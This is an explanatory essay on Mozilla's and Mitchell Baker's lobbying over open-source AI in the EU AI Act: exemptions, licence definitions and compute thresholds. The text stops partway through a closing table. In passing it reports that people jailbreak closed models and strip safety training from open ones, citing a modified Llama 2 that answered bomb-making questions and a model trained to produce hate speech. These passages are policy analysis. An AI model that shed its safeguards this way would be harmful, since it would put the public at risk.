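# Mitchell Baker and Mozilla on AI regulation and open-source exemptions

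## Who spoke for Mozilla on AI regulation, and what did Baker say herself?

Mitchell Baker is an American lawyer and technology executive who co-founded Mozilla, the organisation that makes the Firefox web browser. Mozilla grew out of the open source movement, whose members release software under licences that let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. While the European Union negotiated its AI Act and US officials debated what to do about AI models that anyone can download, Mozilla lobbied in both places for rules that would allow open development. Baker was Mozilla's best-known figure in those years, but her colleagues wrote the policy papers and gave the testimony. Her own public remarks about AI are mostly about principles and rarely about a particular law.

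### Mozilla's structure and Baker's roles

The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit formed in 2003, owns the Mozilla Corporation, a taxpaying company that makes Firefox and earns most of its money from a deal that makes Google the browser's default search engine. Baker told Patel in *Erase browser history*, a 2023 episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, that the Foundation's board elects the Corporation's board every year and the Corporation's board picks the chief executive. At the time, Baker chaired the Foundation's board and ran the Corporation. The Foundation had its own executives and staff, and it turned to AI policy before the rest of Mozilla did. Mark Surman, the Foundation's president, told Tech Brew (2023) that all of the $30 million it spent on policy, advocacy, fellowships and grants had gone to "trustworthy AI" for four or five years.

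Baker stepped down as chief executive on 8 February 2024, after nearly four years in the job according to Silicon Republic's *Mitchell Baker steps down as Mozilla CEO to become chair* (2024). She told Brady, in *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy* (2024), that the decision was her own. Brady described her new role as chair of the Foundation, and Baker called it executive chair of the Corporation in Mozilla's announcement. These accounts are compatible because she chaired both boards. According to the announcement, she would also represent Mozilla in public more consistently, on subjects including policy and open source.

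That arrangement lasted a year, and Baker spent part of it on sabbatical. In a post of 19 February 2025, Mozilla (2025) named new chairs for both boards and announced the end of Baker's tenure "as Chair and a member" of each. Some directories still list her as a Foundation director, but she did not stay on in that role.

People other than Baker dealt with lawmakers for Mozilla. In the EU, Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan handled its work on the AI Act. In the US, Surman spoke to Chuck Schumer and other senators at an AI Insight Forum on 8 November 2023 (Mozilla, 2023). He also gave the forum a written statement. Jenn Taylor Hodges also worked on US policy. Udbhav Tiwari, whom Mozilla identified as its director of global product policy, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on privacy law and AI in July 2024.

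In March 2024, after Baker had stepped down as chief executive, Mozilla submitted comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president. She still chaired both boards, so it is reasonable to associate her with the filing, but the text is Mozilla's and quoting it as hers would be inaccurate.

### Open source, open weights and who answers for a model

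Firefox is fully open source. Anyone may take its code, change it and ship the result, as the Tor Project does to make its privacy browser. Besides code, an AI model has weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it responds) and the data it was trained on. A developer can publish some of these parts and withhold others.

Llama, Meta's family of language models, is open-weight but not open source by the definition that applies to Firefox, although Meta calls it open source. People can download the weights, but the licence forbids certain uses and requires companies with very large user bases to ask for permission, and Meta does not publish the training data. In August 2023, Mozilla was still asking what open source means for AI, and warned that companies could use the word "openness" to avoid scrutiny.

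Llama also illustrates three terms from the AI Act. It is a general-purpose AI model because it can translate, summarise, write code and do much else. Meta, which develops it and puts it on the EU market, is its provider. A small firm that adapts Llama to answer patients' questions for a clinic is a downstream developer. The distinction matters because the small firm took no part in training the model and can tell a regulator very little about how Meta did it. Mozilla has interests on the downstream side through its llamafile project, which packages language models so that a person can run one from a single file on an ordinary computer.

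### The Joint Statement of 2023

The earliest text on open AI models that carries Baker's name is a group letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It appeared around the time of the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its 1,821 signatures include Baker's and Surman's.

The signatories conceded that open models carry risks, because malicious actors can abuse them and "ill-equipped developers" can deploy them badly. But they argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that experience shows public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and added that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition. They said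 openness would help by letting independent researchers study what models can do, giving regulators tools to monitor large systems and making it easier for new companies to enter the market.

The signatories were an unusual mix. Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had a financial or strategic stake in open release. But Joy Buolamwini, Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, researchers known for documenting the harm that AI companies' products do, also signed. So did two serving ministers, Jean-Noël Barrot of France and Audrey Tang of Taiwan, along with the security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

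Such a group could only agree on a letter that left things out. The signatories acknowledge in it that they disagree about how developers should manage and release open source AI. They name no bill, propose no exemption and give no threshold above which a model might be too dangerous to publish. Baker's signature is therefore good evidence that she thought openness helps safety, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what she wanted any legislature to do.

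Fifteen months later, Baker thought supporters of open source AI were winning the argument. In *Paris AI Action Summit*, a Mozilla post she signed on 12 February 2025, she recalled that people at Bletchley had treated open source AI as a risk. In Paris, where she sat on the summit's steering committee, she saw growing recognition that openness is "essential" to AI safety. She cited friendly remarks by Ursula von der Leyen and Narendra Modi, a new $400 million partnership for public interest AI, and a nonprofit for open safety tools. These show that the mood among governments had changed, but they are little evidence of whether open models had turned out to be safe.

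### "Open source must win"

Baker made the case at greater length in two other places. The first was *For the sake of our digital future, open source must win*, an essay for Mozilla's 2024 annual report that she wrote during her sabbatical. The essay, which doesn't mention any laws, compares the AI industry to the software business of the 1990s, when a few companies controlled a market that was nearly impossible to enter without a great deal of money. Baker wrote that closed AI systems are black boxes, which makes them hard to evaluate or trust and leaves fewer developers able to build their own applications.

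The second was a talk in February 2025 at FOSDEM, a yearly gathering of free software developers in Brussels, many of whom dislike generative AI. Baker told them they could not stay out of it. She expected people to carry a personal AI that hears what they hear and remembers what they forget, a kind of external brain, and found the prospect exciting and frightening. She said Microsoft, Google or Sam Altman must not own it. Since nobody was going to stop the technology, she argued, there had to be open alternatives that people could inspect, test, adjust and reproduce.

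An obvious objection to open-source AI is that volunteers who can fix a browser bug on a laptop can't afford to train a frontier model. Baker replied from her own experience that open source was never cheap either. She estimated that AOL, the internet company that then owned the project, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Mozilla before its launch, and said she fought inside AOL for 18 months to get the expensive machines needed to build and test the browser. She also argued that the enormous expense of ChatGPT reflects the wealth of OpenAI's founders more than technical necessity, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just released a strong model built with more limited resources.

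The history is a fair corrective, but her examples only partly support her case. Llama and DeepSeek's models came from companies that could afford to train them and chose to give the weights away. Baker recognised this difficulty, at least with Meta. She said its values differed in many respects from those of the free software community, noted that it had supplied the community's biggest asset for well over a year, and left open whether it was an ally, a "frenemy" or an enemy. Anyone drafting a law that favours open models has to face the same question, because its largest beneficiary may be a very large company.

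The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, and Baker credited this shared definition with getting the concept into EU law. In October 2024 the Initiative published a definition for AI, which requires developers to release the weights and the code for training and running the system on open terms. Developers don't have to release the training data, but they must describe it in enough detail that a skilled person could build a roughly equivalent system. This is a compromise, because developers often have no right to republish what they trained on. Some in the open-source movement think that a system without its data is not open at all.

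Baker said Mozilla endorsed the Initiative's approach. When an audience member objected that a model remains a black box even after its maker opens it, she gave what she called a personal view, not Mozilla's. She hoped the definition reflected "a moment in time" and that the community could later demand more. A practical test might be whether others can reproduce the system, and for that, she said, "you need the data". DeepSeek would also fall short by this standard, because it released its weights under the permissive MIT licence but did not publish its training data.

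### What Baker said about regulation

In her *Decoder* interview with Patel, Baker discussed the regulation of browsers, but nobody raised AI law. She apparently liked talking about regulators. Before the interview, a friend of Patel's at a large technology company advised him to say "European regulators" and let Baker talk for an hour. Patel asked about the Digital Markets Act, the EU law meant to loosen the hold of the biggest platforms, and Baker welcomed the chance to put Firefox's own engine on iPhones. She complained that earlier EU remedies had not always worked, and said regulators need technical knowledge and persistence. Generative AI came up repeatedly, but always as a product and a threat to Google's search business.

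In 2023, Baker seems to have come closest to addressing the AI Act herself in a session on 6 December at eWeek, a conference of the UN's trade and development body. According to Digital Watch's *In Conversation with Mitchell Baker* (2023), she argued that societies waited too long to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI, but warned that stopping AI development might drive it underground. Software generated that account, and its publisher does not vouch for its accuracy, so it supports only a general impression that Baker favoured early regulation. EU negotiators began their final round of talks on the AI Act the same day, but the account does not mention the Act.

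At FOSDEM, Baker said that governments now regulate open source, so developers have to engage with them. Her main example was the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a product security law that creates a category of "open source software steward" for organisations such as foundations that support open projects. She also mentioned a new US export rule that made an exception for the weights of open models, and wondered whether such controls would affect the open-source community. She did not mention the AI Act, whose open-source exemption was by then law. There is no statement from Baker to cite on that exemption or on where its limits should lie.

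### Does the lesson from software security carry over?

At FOSDEM, Baker responded to the claim that open models are dangerous by saying that the question about AI vulnerabilities was largely the same one she had faced in Firefox's early years. People constantly told her then that open code was less secure, and she answered that closed products had similar holes that their users could not see.

The mechanism is well understood for software. Someone reads or attacks the published code, finds a flaw and reports it. Programmers fix the flaw, and Firefox downloads the fix automatically for most users. Attackers can read the code too, but defenders have an advantage because the person running a vulnerable browser is usually the one who would suffer from an attack, and so wants the update.

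Weights are harder to inspect than code because they are billions of numbers, and nobody can spot a dangerous tendency in them the way a programmer spots a missing check. Outsiders can still experiment on an open model far more freely than on a closed one, so this part of the analogy holds in a weaker form. The analogy fails for repair, because a developer who learns that a model helps with cyberattacks can publish a better version but cannot recall or patch the copies people already hold. Someone who wants the help will keep the old file. Holders can also retrain an open model to remove its refusals, often cheaply. Baker mentioned an example in passing in her talk, when she described the first Llama model as "released or leaked or whatever". Meta had offered it to approved researchers in February 2023, but copies were circulating publicly within about a week, and Meta could not get them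 back.

A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can change it for everyone at once and cut off an abuser. It can also hide the model's failures, and users regularly talk closed models out of their refusals, so Baker has a point when she denies that secrecy amounts to safety. But the Joint Statement named two dangers, ill-equipped developers and malicious actors, and the browser analogy addresses only the first, because a malicious actor will not install a fix that an ill-equipped developer, like a Firefox user, would welcome. The defence of open models against the second danger has to rest on marginal risk, meaning how much harm an open model makes possible beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow. That risk cannot be estimated from twenty-five years of shipping browsers.

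## What did Mozilla ask the EU to do about open-source AI?

Mozilla wanted the AI Act to put legal duties on the companies that train large models, and lighter duties on people who publish models openly. These aims conflict because an open model can come from a very large company and can do the same harm as a closed one. Mozilla addressed this problem in five texts between April 2022 and August 2023, and wrote far more about imposing duties than about reducing them.

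### A law built around intended use

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system was classified by its intended use, and high-risk uses included screening CVs and judging creditworthiness. It was unclear how to classify a model with no particular intended use. *How to make sure the EU AI Act delivers on its promise* (Gahntz, 2022) gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A customer can use it to summarise a short story, which is low-risk, or to assess student essays, which is high-risk, and OpenAI does not necessarily know which the customer is doing.

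Under Article 28 of the draft, anyone who adapted a model for a high-risk use became its provider and took on all of a provider's duties. A small firm that built an essay-grading tool on GPT-3 would have had to document training data it had never seen, while OpenAI would have had no obligations. Some member states and members of the European Parliament wanted to shield developers entirely from responsibility for how customers used their systems. Gahntz called that "an enormous handout to some of the AI industry's most successful players".

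In late 2022, national governments in the Council of the EU agreed on a different text. Their *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2022) extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that people might use in a high-risk way, and gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law entered into force to work out how they would apply. But Article 4c exempted any provider that had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions.

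Mozilla saw this as a loophole for large developers. The clause required providers to make the exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. Read strictly, the second condition would have invalidated nearly every disclaimer, because anyone who sells a general-purpose model has reason to expect some misuse. But providers could easily add a disclaimer to a manual, and nobody knew how strictly regulators would read the condition.

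### The 2022 brief and its recruitment example

Mozilla published its alternative on 9 November 2022, while the Council was still finishing its text. The brief, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), argued that general-purpose AI included much more than the well-known language models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold ready-made models through their cloud services for tasks such as detecting objects in images, and these often had no stated purpose either. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* (2022) warned that exempting them because they did not fit the Commission's framework would risk "creating a dangerous loophole".

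The brief's main proposal was to give each duty to whoever can meet it, rather than look for one responsible party. In Mozilla's example, Company A wants an AI model to summarise writing samples from job applicants. Company B sells access to a suitable model over the internet, without handing over the model itself. A then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on samples and summaries from earlier applicants. Because the system helps to select employees, the Act would treat it as high-risk.

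| Duty in the draft Act | Company A, the employer | Company B, the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Check and document the original training data (Article 10) | Cannot: it has no access to the data, which may be a trade secret | Can |
| Check and document the fine-tuning data (Article 10) | Can | Cannot: A holds the data |
| Document the model's design and architecture (Article 11) | Cannot | Can |
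| Test accuracy and robustness for this use | Can | Cannot: it does not know how A will use the model |
| Arrange human oversight of the recruitment process | Can | Cannot |

Neither company could comply if the law made it solely responsible. Mozilla wanted B to meet every duty it could, undergo the Act's conformity assessment (the check that a system satisfies the legal requirements) and give A the information it lacked. A would test the system in near-real conditions and keep people in charge of it. One detail of the example is doubtful. A company that fine-tunes a model on someone else's servers normally has to upload its data there, so B might well hold the applicants' samples. Even then, B wouldn't know what a fair summary of a job application looks like at A.

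The Council's October draft and an opinion from the Parliament's legal affairs committee both named open-source models in their definitions of general-purpose AI, so a group of volunteers who posted a model online would have become its provider, with the full set of duties. Mozilla expected such groups to stop posting models, which would leave more research inside large companies and out of public view. It asked the EU to exclude an open model from the shared scheme only if the developer had not released it as a commercial service and downstream developers could get the information they needed to comply. Whoever then adapted the model for a high-risk use would become the provider, as in the Commission's draft.

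So Mozilla accepted for open models the rule it rejected for closed ones. It reasoned that A's difficulty came from missing information, which open release supplies. This is only partly convincing. If B had published its model, data and documentation, A could in principle check them all. But A is an employer that wants some summaries. The Pile, a well-known open training dataset, is 800 gigabytes, and permission to audit that much data is of little use to a firm without the staff to do it.

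### The experts' brief of April 2023

By spring 2023 ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI the most contested part of the Act, and Mozilla joined a campaign for strict rules. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, asked for a broad definition that would still apply once attention moved on from chatbots, and for duties that begin when a developer collects data. They also opposed standard disclaimers, which they compared to privacy notices that fail to inform anyone, and warned against narrow benchmark tests that developers could treat as a checkbox exercise. Gahntz was one of the eight people who led the work, and Surman, Birhane and the Mozilla Foundation itself signed it. Surman said in the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* (2023) that the law had to cover models like ChatGPT and Bard because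 people would certainly use them in fields such as healthcare and banking.

This brief is hard to reconcile with the exclusion Mozilla had requested five months earlier. Gebru and colleagues wrote that some harms persist wherever a model is used, such as hate speech or the repetition of private phone numbers it memorised in training, and that these "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". If that is right, a law that exempts the original developer of an open model leaves those harms with people who cannot fix them. The brief does not include a reply Mozilla could have made, that a downstream developer who has the weights can retrain the model, while the customer of a closed service can do so only as far as the seller allows. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), a note from a European group that campaigns for open technology, observed that the brief does not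 treat open-source AI separately.

### What counts as open?

The Parliament's committees adopted their version of the Act on 11 May 2023. It exempted openly licensed AI "components" from most of the law but did not exempt foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A new Article 28b gave the providers of those models many duties, whatever the licence. But a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) stated that posting components on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) pointed out that a developer who only uploaded an open model could not tell which of these passages applied.

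*Openness and AI* (2023), Mozilla's response in early August, made three recommendations. One was to define open source. Mozilla wanted special treatment only for releases under licences that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which does not allow restrictions on what people may do with the work. This excludes Llama and releases under the "responsible AI" licences (RAIL) that some research projects use to forbid harmful uses. Mozilla argued that if lawmakers wanted to favour such releases too, they should do so explicitly rather than stretch the meaning of "open source". Mozilla also wanted the Act to specify the minimum set of components that a developer must release, and suggested including weights and training data.

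Mozilla wanted a strict definition of open source because companies could use a loose one to claim exemptions. But BLOOM, a multilingual language model that the article presents as an open-source project in the public interest, would not have met Mozilla's definition because it was released under a RAIL licence. The more than 1,200 researchers who worked on it, with a grant of French public computing time, would have needed a separate exemption. Mozilla's suggested list also included training data, which the Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI does not require developers to release. If the EU had adopted the list word for word, a model could have met this accepted definition without qualifying as open source under EU law.

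### What counts as commercial?

Mozilla also asked the EU to explain when a project becomes commercial. In 2022 it had said that projects should be excluded only if their release was non-commercial. Now it wrote that a test based only on the intent to commercialise was appealing at first glance but raised "an array of thorny questions". Companies such as Meta and Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, had released some of the most widely used open models, in some cases for commercial purposes. Mozilla also asked whether a programmer with a day job would be a commercial actor if they received some money for maintaining an open component that businesses also use. The draft did not settle this. Mozilla looked to the Cyber Resilience Act for a solution, because it expected lawmakers there to combine a revenue threshold of 10 to 20 million or more with room for exceptions.

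Mozilla's criticism did not quite match its own earlier test, which concerned how a developer offers a model, not what the developer hopes to gain. Meta lets people download Llama for free and run it themselves, so it could have argued that it had released the model "not as a commercial service". Mozilla's other condition, about information for downstream developers, was more likely to disqualify Meta, because Meta does not share its training data. Mozilla did not repeat that condition in 2023, though its request for a list of required components would have served some of the same purpose.

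The larger change was that Mozilla, which in 2022 had asked the EU to exclude qualifying open models, asked in 2023 for "proportional obligations" instead. This was its third recommendation, under the heading "Openness doesn't absolve from responsibility". Mozilla reasoned that the more a developer publishes, the easier it becomes for others to comply, because they can test a model if they have the weights and examine the data if they have the dataset. The original developer of a very open model could therefore do less. Mozilla wanted regulators to judge hard cases one by one, so that nobody could escape liability merely by labelling a product open source.

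A volunteer project might not welcome a case-by-case assessment, because it wants to know before it publishes whether the law applies and would only find out afterwards. Mozilla also did not say who would make these assessments or which duties should be reduced, though it had itself complained that the draft left too much unclear. In *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025), Mozilla recalled its lobbying as a push for "proportionate treatment" of open-source developers. That describes its 2023 lobbying well, but the 2022 brief used "proportionate" to introduce a complete exclusion.

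### The letter to Parliament's negotiators

On 10 August 2023 Gahntz wrote to Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act and were negotiating the final text with the Council and the Commission. The letter, the Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), lists three points that "should not be up for negotiation". First, original developers must have duties, and companies along the supply chain must share information. Second, developers must not be able to avoid responsibility with a boilerplate disclaimer, which the Council had proposed allowing. Third, the definition must cover any system without one specific purpose, not only the language and image models then in the news.

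Gahntz raised open source outside the three things not to trade away, in a later list of details that Parliament could refine. That list also included a remark that benchmarks quickly go out of date and a suggestion that the definition of a foundation model should consider model size and computing power. On open source, Gahntz asked for proportionate obligations tailored to what developers are able to do, and warned that the Act might otherwise favour proprietary AI. The placement is good evidence that an exemption was not Mozilla's top priority, since a lobbyist who cared most about one would very likely have included it among the three.

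In a footnote, Gahntz added that Mozilla did not mean to exempt itself from obligations "in the context of our own commercial activities". It wanted the relief for others, such as "small-scale and community-driven open source AI projects". This addresses the obvious suspicion that Mozilla, which owns a technology company, was lobbying for itself. Mozilla still has an interest in the outcome, because a company that builds on other people's models benefits when those models are free and when their developers must document them.

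### What other supporters of open AI asked for

Two weeks earlier, six organisations had published a more technical proposal. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, and Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models, wrote it with Creative Commons, Open Future and two non-profit research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. Mozilla did not sign the paper but praised it for bringing "much needed clarity".

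In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the coalition went through Article 28b and picked out duties that a volunteer group could not perform:

- A quality management system requires staff who know the law, and a finished product to set standards for.
- Independent auditors may cost money that a volunteer project does not have.
- Only the owner of the computers can measure the energy that training consumes, and open projects usually borrow theirs.
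- Someone has to keep the documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI itself had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal existence.

The coalition proposed two tiers of duties in place of the single list. Every foundation model on the market or in service would need risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. The remaining duties would apply only to models that a developer deploys commercially or that pass a threshold, which a new AI Office would set and revise. The final Act also has tiers. It frees open models from some duties but gives no exemption to those with systemic risk, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025).

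The coalition also wanted the Act to state that posting open components in a public repository does not place them on the market or put them into service. Even the basic tier of its scheme covered only models on the market or in service, so a developer who only uploaded a model would arguably have had no obligations, though Mozilla's "proportional obligations" imply that such a developer has some.

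The coalition's best evidence for openness came from Lensa, an app that turned photographs into flattering portraits and produced sexualised pictures of women. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, a model trained on a public LAION dataset. A journalist searched that dataset and found specific images that encouraged the sexualised output. She could not have done this with a closed model, or with an open-weight model whose training data is secret. The case therefore supports Mozilla's demand that the law name the parts a developer must release.

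Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a set of amendments from the same year, went further. It would have limited Article 28b to models intended for high-risk systems and required every high-risk system to use a compliant model. Sharing a model for free would have counted as placing it on the market only if done in the course of commercial activity. Anyone releasing an open model commercially for other uses would only have had to make "best efforts" towards principles such as safety and fairness.

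Stability AI proposed a sensible way to establish intent by looking at a developer's contracts, public statements and financial interests, including future ones. By that standard, many of its own releases would have been commercial. But its main amendment brought back the intended-use test that Mozilla had spent more than a year trying to remove from the Act. Developers that named no high-risk use would again have escaped the main duties, even if their models were closed, because the amendment was not limited to open models.

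### The case for no exemption

The most forceful opposition came on 4 December 2023, two days before the final round of talks began. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that companies and advocacy groups were close to winning exemptions for what he called "unsecured" models. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023) argued that nearly every rule he could think of for open models also made sense for closed ones. Developers of closed models can follow the rules more easily because they can repair a model, watch for misuse and limit how much each user generates. An open model's licence won't deter people who already break the law, so on this view an exemption rewards developers for giving up control.

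Harris cited a version of Llama 2 that other people had stripped of its safety training and put online. One of his students got it running on a laptop in 15 minutes, and it gave "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers about making bombs. Harris also cited a model that another developer had trained on posts from the forum 4chan to produce hate speech. People downloaded it more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face took it down, and it remained available elsewhere.

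That second model is a serious problem for Mozilla's position because its creator built it on an open model from EleutherAI, which Mozilla had named as the kind of public-interest project that deserved consideration. EleutherAI would easily have passed the 2022 test. Knowing whether a developer makes money helps in judging how much regulatory compliance it can afford, but is of little use in predicting what strangers will do with the model.

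The closest Mozilla came to a reply was its August article, which acknowledged that powerful models could be abused, held that open developers remain responsible, and asked for "strong guardrails" against anyone who used openness to hide from scrutiny. But its argument that openness makes compliance easier applies to people who intend to comply, like company A in the recruitment example, and not to someone who wants to produce hate speech. The value of wide access does not settle the matter either. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that many critics of open release distinguish between letting more people use a model and releasing its weights. Company B's customers, for example, could use its model without having a copy of it.

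A better defence of Mozilla's position was how much the alternative would have restricted. Harris accepted that some open models are harmless and wanted rules based on thresholds, but one threshold he suggested, a training cost of $100,000, would have caught academic and non-profit projects. He also wanted a pause on new releases until developers could ensure that removing a model's safeguards would cost about as much as training a similar model from scratch. No developer of open models knew how to do that in 2023, so the pause would have had no foreseeable end for any capable model.

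## What did the AI Act grant, and how has the exemption worked?

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, provides relief for openly licensed AI in two main places. Article 2(12) covers AI systems, meaning finished tools such as a chatbot or a CV screener, and provides very little relief. Article 53(2) covers the general-purpose models on which developers build such systems, and exempts some model providers from a lot of paperwork. Neither article exempts the largest models from the Act's safety duties.

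### What the two articles exempt

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are marketed or put into service as high-risk, banned by Article 5, or covered by Article 50, which sets transparency rules for chatbots and for generators of text, images, audio and video. That leaves systems such as spam filters and video-game AI, whose developers have no real obligations under the Act anyway, as Linux Foundation Europe pointed out. The law firm Orrick concluded in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the exemption "ultimately has little practical effect".

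Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this to regulators on request.
- Give downstream developers enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with the law themselves.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
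- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

Article 53(2) waives the requirements to document a model and to give information to downstream developers if the model is open. Article 54(6) frees developers of open models outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. They must all still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Lawmakers explained in Recital 104 that an open release does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or how it respected copyright.

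The rationale for the waiver is that openness can substitute for documentation, which is only partly true. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, but it can withhold testing and evaluation results, which the waived documentation would also have covered.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to Recital 104, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a provider from these duties. That makes sense, because publishing a model's weights lets other people test it but does not ensure that anyone has, and does not stop criminals from using it. Lawmakers went a little further than this argument required, since they also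 restored the documentation duties that the exemption lifts for other open models, which openness partly fulfils.

### How the Commission defines an open model

The Act leaves the term "free and open-source licence" fairly vague. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, define it in more detail. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

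To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The licence may still ask for credit and require others to share their adapted versions on the same terms. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, and requiring companies with more than a certain number of users to get an extra licence.

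The Commission made one concession to developers who worry about misuse. A licence may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups. Orrick noted that this passage was not in the draft guidelines. It is hard to reconcile with an earlier paragraph, which allows no restrictions on use except those about credit and sharing terms. It also departs from the Open Source Initiative's definition. BLOOM's "responsible AI" licence might pass the Commission's test, though it would have failed Mozilla's.

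The components a developer must publish are the weights and other parameters, information on the architecture, and information on use. The information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what others need to build it into a product. Training data and training code are not on the list. DeepSeek's models therefore seem to meet the licence and component tests.

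The developer must also not make money from access to the model. Monetisation includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model free, requiring users to buy support, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. The Commission also counts collecting users' personal data, unless the collection serves only the model's security. Posting the model in an open repository does not count by itself, and a developer may sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free one.

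### Three models under the rules

The Act's thresholds depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a typical large language model, the European Commission uses this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words that it learns from. The factor of 6 arises because each token requires about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects the model. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

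Suppose a volunteer group trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and releases it under the MIT licence:

6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^22

This is less than a fifth of 10^23, so the model probably isn't a general-purpose model. The group therefore has no obligations under Article 53 and doesn't need an exemption. If the group had trained the same model on 18 trillion tokens, the result would have been 1.6 × 10^23, and it would have had to write a copyright policy and a training summary. The threshold can produce odd results. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is below the threshold and one with 600 million is above it, because the smaller model trained on about eleven times as many tokens.

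The Commission raised this threshold after a public consultation. Several of the models it had used to set its earlier, lower figure came from academics and research non-profits, and it decided that these did not represent what the Act should cover. The group may also fall outside the Act for a second reason, since the Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". But the Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, which is nearly the opposite of what EleutherAI's coalition had requested. It also says that each case needs its own assessment.

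Next, take a company whose model anyone can download for free, except that businesses with more than 700 million monthly users must ask for a licence. Meta has used this condition for Llama. It affects very few companies, but it disqualifies the licence, so the provider owes all four duties. If the company dropped the condition and kept a narrow ban on, say, weapons development, it would probably qualify, however rich it was. (Meta also refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. Providers who don't sign have to prove their compliance some other way, and the Commission has warned them to expect more questions.)

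Finally, imagine a non-profit that publishes its weights, code and training data for a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The Act presumes a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has systemic risk, so the non-profit gets no exemption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished. It can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission expects that standard to rise, so the non-profit might have a decent case for a model of this size in late 2026. But it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

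If it loses, it will have those duties, and some of them fit an open release badly. A provider has to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission can require the provider to recall it, but the non-profit has no control over copies that people have already downloaded.

### The dispute over acceptable-use policies

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its early drafts called for providers to have an acceptable-use policy, which is a list of prohibited uses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can enforce this policy by closing accounts. But if a developer has to impose one on everyone who downloads the weights, the licence can no longer permit use for any purpose, so the model is no longer open source by the usual definition.

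According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the first draft would have made it impossible for open-source projects to comply. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made the policies optional. Linux Foundation Europe explained that a developer could now answer "none exists" where the documentation template asks for a policy.

The change applied to closed models too. Below the post, one reader predicted that large closed developers would be "extremely happy" about that. An Initiative staff member replied that an exemption for open source alone would have been enough, but that such policies are more or less unenforceable once people run a model on their own machines. The Initiative took credit for the change, while Linux Foundation Europe credited "open source advocates" in general.

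### What became of Mozilla's requests

The AI Act gave Mozilla a good part of what it had asked for in 2022 and 2023, but there is little evidence that Mozilla's lobbying was the reason. The same Initiative staff member, who used to work for the EU, claims to have been responsible for creating the Act's open-source exemption. Mozilla describes its own lobbying but does not claim credit for the result.

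| Issue | What Mozilla wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
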